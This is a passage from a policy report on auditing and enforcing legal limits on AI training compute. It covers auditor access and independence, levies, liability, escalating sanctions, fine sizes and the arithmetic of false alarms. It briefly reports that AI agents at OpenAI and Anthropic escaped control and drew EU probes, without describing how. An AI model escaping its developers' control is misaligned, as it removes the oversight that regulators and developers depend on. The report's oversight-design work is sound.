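Developers also control how much time an evaluator gets. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to five working days with OpenAI's Astra model and received four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators follow, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A compute auditor could need longer, since re-running parts of a large training run can take weeks.

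A dispute at OpenAI shows that contact with evaluators can be risky for a developer's own staff. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped with the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, during which OpenAI gave METR access to internal records. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's claim that the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

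OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information, and that it did not fire anyone for raising safety concerns. It also alleges misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company says it remains committed to outside assessors and agrees with the recommendations in the former employees' open letter.

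Outsiders cannot tell who is right. An auditor depends on staff to answer its questions, but the former employees say their colleagues are now afraid to talk. Without a written rule on what staff may tell an auditor, a company can treat the same conversation as either cooperation or a leak.

### Adding compute to a safety audit

These audits mostly check whether a model behaves safely or whether the company follows its own safety procedures. An auditor could check both and still not know how many chips the developer used. To verify a limit on compute, the auditor would also need the developer's chip inventory, job logs and invoices, and someone on its team who knows how data centres work.

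The auditor would also need records from companies that did not sign the White House Accord, including Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, which supply much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute. An auditor that OpenAI hired could ask OpenAI for copies of Microsoft's invoices, but would have no right to see Microsoft's meter readings. Nvidia did sign, which could be useful if it agreed to share its chips' serial numbers, though the accord concerns the safety of models.

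A safety evaluator can start when a model is nearly finished, but a compute auditor has to start before training, in time to seal the logs. Some safety evaluators want to start earlier too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). If evaluators and compute auditors both worked inside a developer during training, they could share secure rooms and background checks. They should still report separately, because a training run can be unlawful even if the resulting model is safe.

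### A specification

For a legal limit within one country, a government agency should run the system and hire private firms for much of the routine work. The firms would supply staff the agency might struggle to recruit, and the agency would keep the decisions that a developer has most reason to influence.

**Appointment.** The agency licenses audit firms and assigns them to developers, choosing by lot if several qualify. A firm cannot audit a developer if it sells consulting to that developer or promotes the developer's products, so Accenture could not audit Anthropic. Alder can object to an auditor only for a conflict of interest. Different firms audit Alder and Cedar so that one corrupt auditor cannot make both reports match, and the agency compares the results.

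Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay 0.05% of their AI-related capital spending, or roughly $10–50 million each, into an independent fund that chooses and pays the assessors. A levy on chips would be easier to check. At $9 a year for each H100 equivalent, the five developers in Epoch AI's estimate would together pay about $55 million a year, including about $16 million from OpenAI. The levy would be around 0.05% of the cost of renting the same chips for a year at $2 an hour. Charging by the chip avoids rewarding a developer for understating its hours. The auditor's basic fee does not depend on its findings.

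**Access.** The auditor can inspect chip inventories, meter readings, invoices and sealed job logs at the developer and its providers, and can visit without notice. It examines code, data and models only in a guarded room that the developer also monitors. The law protects employees who answer an auditor's questions through an agreed channel. Koivula and Tlaie would also give assessors a protected way to report interference and penalize companies that retaliate.

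An auditing firm stays with a company for three years, then another firm takes over. The agency staggers these changes so that it never has to replace every auditor at once. Individual auditors must wait two years before they can work for a company they have audited, and they may not own its shares.

Within 60 days of each audit, the agency publishes whether the auditor could confirm that the developer stayed within the limit, how long the auditor had, and which records the auditor asked for but did not get. The dates and sizes of individual runs remain confidential. Rivals would learn more from a plain verdict than accounting firms' clients learned from the PCAOB's ungraded reports.

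**Liability.** An auditor that signs off on work it did not do owes damages of up to ten times its fee, and must carry insurance for that amount. Damages are capped because the harm from one missed training run could exceed everything the firm owns, and few firms would apply for a licence if they were liable for all of it. An auditor that raises an honest but mistaken concern owes nothing. Insurers would have a more natural role in overseeing auditors than in checking developers, since they would have to judge how carefully an audit firm works before covering it.

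**Review.** A separate team rechecks all large jobs and a random 20% of the rest. Its findings determine the auditor's bonus and whether the auditor keeps its licence. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were not eligible to audit the plants they rechecked, so they could not win business from those plants. The same rule should apply here, and a national laboratory or a non-profit evaluator could do the work. The agency should also test auditors with planted errors, an approach based on a 2012 theory by the economist David Rahman. It could ask Cedar to leave a known job out of its records, then see whether the auditor reports the gap. If real breaches are rare, planted ones may be the only regular evidence that an auditor would notice a real one.

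## What should happen when a report is false or a limit is broken?

If an auditor cannot reconcile Alder's report with Cedar's, someone has to decide whether Alder broke the limit, choose a response and carry it out. One agency could do all three, but each requires a different kind of independence.

### Who finds, who decides, who acts

The verifier should report facts, such as that 60 million chip-hours are unexplained and that Alder refused to show its logs. A separate authority, which can also weigh the harm to Alder's customers, should decide whether those facts amount to a breach and how to respond. A provider or chip supplier then carries out the decision. If every finding led automatically to a shutdown, verifiers would hesitate to report small discrepancies. Separating the roles also means a government that wants to forgive a breach has to do so openly, instead of pressing the verifier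 to change the finding.

In nuclear inspection, IAEA inspectors collect the evidence, a board of member states decides whether a country has complied, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. The process is slow. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions 15 months later. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 chips takes less than five months, so a compute regime would have to authorise some temporary measures in advance.

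### A ladder of responses

Like the villages Ostrom studied, a compute regime should start with mild responses and keep the severe ones for serious or repeated offences. Neither the United States nor the EU limits training compute, so the powers in the table come from laws on reporting, AI models and chip exports.

| Response | When it fits | US power | EU power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Small gap between two reports | Export officials can ask for a supplier's records | Request for information |
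| Corrected report | Honest mistake | Lower export penalties for companies that come forward | Fines for misleading answers encourage correction |
| Special inspection | Gap large enough to hide a forbidden run, or no explanation | Checks on exported chips | Evaluation of a model |
| Limit on new capacity | Inspection leaves the gap unexplained | Export licence requirements and conditions | None in the AI Act |
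| Suspension of a workload | Probable breach in progress | No clear power over a single training run | Restriction or recall of a model |
| Loss of access to chips | Deliberate or repeated breach | Entity List and export bans | None in the AI Act |

The first step is to ask the developer about the mismatch, because many mismatches will be mistakes. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request for information under the AI Act must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. The Commission can ask for the documents a developer must keep, which include a record of training compute. It sent its first requests in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory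 Powers*. According to Mondaq, the questions were about safety, security, copyright and training data.

If Alder discovers that it left out 5 million chip-hours of failed jobs, it should be able to correct its report without a penalty. If it deliberately reported a false figure, it should be penalized even if it stayed within the limit, because the same false figure could have hidden a breach. In the United States, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years.

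The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes the EU power closest to a special inspection. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and anything open to the developer's own employees. But because the power is for evaluating a model, it might not let an inspector count the chips where the model was trained. American export officials do look at chips, as they did at Megaspeed, but export law gives them little reason to enter an American developer's data centre in the United States.

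A developer may refuse an inspection. In 1993 the IAEA found that its samples did not match North Korea's account of its plutonium, and asked to inspect two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The request was still somewhat useful because the refusal warned other governments. A compute law should treat an unjustified refusal as a breach in itself, so the authority can respond without first proving what the developer was hiding.

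A limit on new capacity puts pressure on a developer but leaves its existing services running. In the United States, BIS can sometimes impose one by letter. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November rule lets BIS notify a company that it needs a licence for particular items because of the risk of misuse. Nvidia received a letter of this kind in August 2022 about selling A100 and H100 chips to China. Licences can also carry quantity limits. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for certain chip exports to China, including a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped for use in the United States. These controls do not apply to an American developer that installs its chips in Texas.

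The law is weakest on suspending a workload. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can make a developer's own promises binding. In an emergency, it can order interim measures, including a ban on release, before opening formal proceedings. These powers could keep Alder's model off the European market, but would probably not stop Alder from training it. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying the rules would not apply during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market.

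The escape of OpenAI's agents may become the first test of these powers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The United States has used loss of access several times, and the case of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, shows how powerful it can be. In 2017 ZTE settled charges over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and BIS agreed to suspend a seven-year ban on buying American goods. In April 2018 BIS concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and activated the ban. ZTE relied on American chips, so it halted its main operations within a month. Trump then intervened, and BIS settled for $1 billion, another $400 million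 in escrow, a new board, and compliance monitors inside the company.

A suspended ban would suit compute limits well because the developer would keep its chips as long as it passed its audits. Seagate accepted a suspended ban in 2023, along with a $300 million penalty, for selling hard drives to Huawei without a licence. The ZTE case also shows the danger of leaving the decision to a politician, who may trade a sanction for something unrelated. Published criteria and written reasons would make such a trade harder.

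### Are the fines large enough?

The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. One with a turnover below €500 million could owe at most €15 million, a small fraction of the $140 million it costs to rent chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The cap is therefore weakest against a well-funded new company with little revenue.

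The maximum civil penalty for a US export violation is $374,474, according to the Compute Law Blog, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For an unlicensed sale of one $3.45 million rack, the maximum would be $6.9 million. A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that maximum, the penalty for one violation lasting a 145-day training run would be $36 million, about a quarter of the cost of renting the chips.

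For a compute limit, basing the fine on the size of the hidden run would make more sense. A developer that spends $140 million on a run presumably expects to gain at least that much. If the chance of getting caught is 40%, the fine would have to be at least $350 million to remove the expected profit.

### Most alarms may be false

Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 workloads, of which five break the rule. Its test detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of lawful workloads. On average it will raise 4.5 true alarms (90% of 5) and 19.9 false ones (2% of 995). Only about 18% of the alarms are true, so if the regulator shut off every flagged workload, it would be wrong about four times out of five.

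A second check can change this greatly if it uses different evidence. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, and the regulator acts only when both raise an alarm.

| Test | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
| Second check with independent errors | 4.05 | 0.4 | 91% |
| Second check that repeats half of the first check's false alarms | 4.05 | 10.1 | 29% |

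The last row shows that running another classifier on the same power readings would not be enough, because a lawful job with an unusual power pattern could set off both classifiers. If the first alarm came from power readings, the second check should re-run part of the job or compare the chip-hours with invoices. A second check also clears some real violations, so the regulator now misses about one of the five violations instead of one in ten.

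These results also depend on how common violations are. If 50 of the 1,000 workloads broke the rule, 70% of the first alarms would be true. A regulator can therefore take an alarm more seriously when the developer has already filed a false report.

Waiting for the second check could let a dangerous run finish. After the first alarm alone, pausing the run is worthwhile if stopping a real violation avoids more than 4.4 times the harm that a mistaken pause causes. A short pause in training may meet that test, since 20,000 idle chips cost $960,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour and the developer can resume from its last saved copy. Ending the run or closing the account should require the second check.

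### Why a shut-off is blunt

Cedar can close Alder's account in minutes, but the same account may run a chatbot for millions of people and software that other businesses built on Alder's models. Those customers did nothing wrong, and some of them, such as a hospital, could suffer more from the shut-off than Alder would. Large developers should therefore have to keep training and public services on separate clusters, so that an authority can suspend one without the other.

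Shutting off Alder's access at one provider may also fail to stop the run. If Alder has a saved copy of its half-trained model, it can continue training at Elm. The order has to reach every provider at once, which is another reason to give the decision to a body that can see all their records.

No outside provider can cut off a developer that runs on chips owned by its own corporate group, as Google DeepMind does. An authority would need a court order and inspectors who could disconnect the cluster. It could also stop deliveries of new chips and spare parts, but that would take months to have much effect.

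### The right to answer

A developer needs a chance to contest a finding before it loses a model or pays a large fine. Under the Commission's July 2026 regulation, the developer gets the preliminary findings, access to the file, and at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission's experts must be independent, and the developer can object to any whose independence is in doubt. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

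To show that an alarm was false, Alder might need to see Cedar's meter readings or the workings of a classifier that Cedar keeps secret. The European Commission's procedure for confidential documents could solve this problem. In most cases, the Commission lets named outside lawyers and technical experts read unredacted documents, provided they do not show them to the company they represent.

American export law gives companies less protection against its harshest measures than against milder ones. A company can have a hearing before BIS imposes a civil penalty, but not before BIS puts it on the Entity List. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. Companies may not know what a rule requires in time to comply. For example, National Law Review calls BIS's new reading of its 2023 restrictions retroactive. A compute law would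 raise the same problem if it didn't define what counts as one training run.

A provider's emergency pause could last up to 72 hours, and an independent judge could extend it to 21 days while the second check took place. That is a long time if a run on 100,000 chips takes 29 days. If the alarm turned out to be false, the regime should pay for the idle time. Idling 20,000 chips for 21 days would cost about $20 million.

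### Heavy penalties can keep parties out

In the earlier repeated game, a heavier penalty could make up for weak detection. That result assumes the parties have already joined. If joining is voluntary, an honest developer that expects false accusations may prefer to stay out.

Let *V* be the yearly benefit of joining, after the costs of complying, and let *G* be what a member gains by cheating. A cheater pays the fine *F* with probability *p*, and an honest member pays it by mistake with probability *q*. The honest member does better than the cheater if (*p* − *q*)*F* is at least *G*, and better than an outsider if *qF* is no more than *V*. A workable fine therefore has to satisfy

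*G* / (*p* − *q*) ≤ *F* ≤ *V* / *q*.

Suppose cheating is worth $150 million, joining is worth $100 million, and each developer runs 50 workloads a year. A cheater breaks the rule in one of the 50. The regulator imposes at most one fine a year, and its tests have the error rates from the false-alarm example.

| | Fine after the first alarm | Fine only after an independent second check |
|---|---|---|
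| Chance that an honest developer pays | 64% | 2% |
| Chance that a cheater pays | 96% | 81% |
| Smallest fine that deters cheating | $459 million | $189 million |
| Largest fine an honest developer would accept | $157 million | $5.0 billion |

With only the first check, no fine both deters cheating and keeps honest developers participating. Adding the second check makes a wide range of fines workable, even though it catches fewer cheaters. Catching more cheaters without accusing more honest members would lower the fine needed to deter cheating, and would not discourage honest developers from joining. But better detection can require access to trade secrets, which reduces *V*. A developer that intends to cheat would also prefer weak detection, but if it declines to join, its absence is at least some evidence of its intentions.

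Countries have left agreements to avoid penalties. Under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. Canada was far above its target and announced its withdrawal in December 2011. Its environment minister said complying would have cost about $14 billion.

An agreement can also make membership more valuable. For example, suppliers could sell advanced chips only to members, or inspectors could share safety research with members. The EU offers a smaller reward. When it sets a developer's fine, it considers the commitments the developer made under the EU's voluntary code of practice.

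The United States is trying to deter evasion by putting pressure on countries as well as companies. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. These threats work best on countries that depend on American chips, so they would have less effect on China as its own chip production grows.
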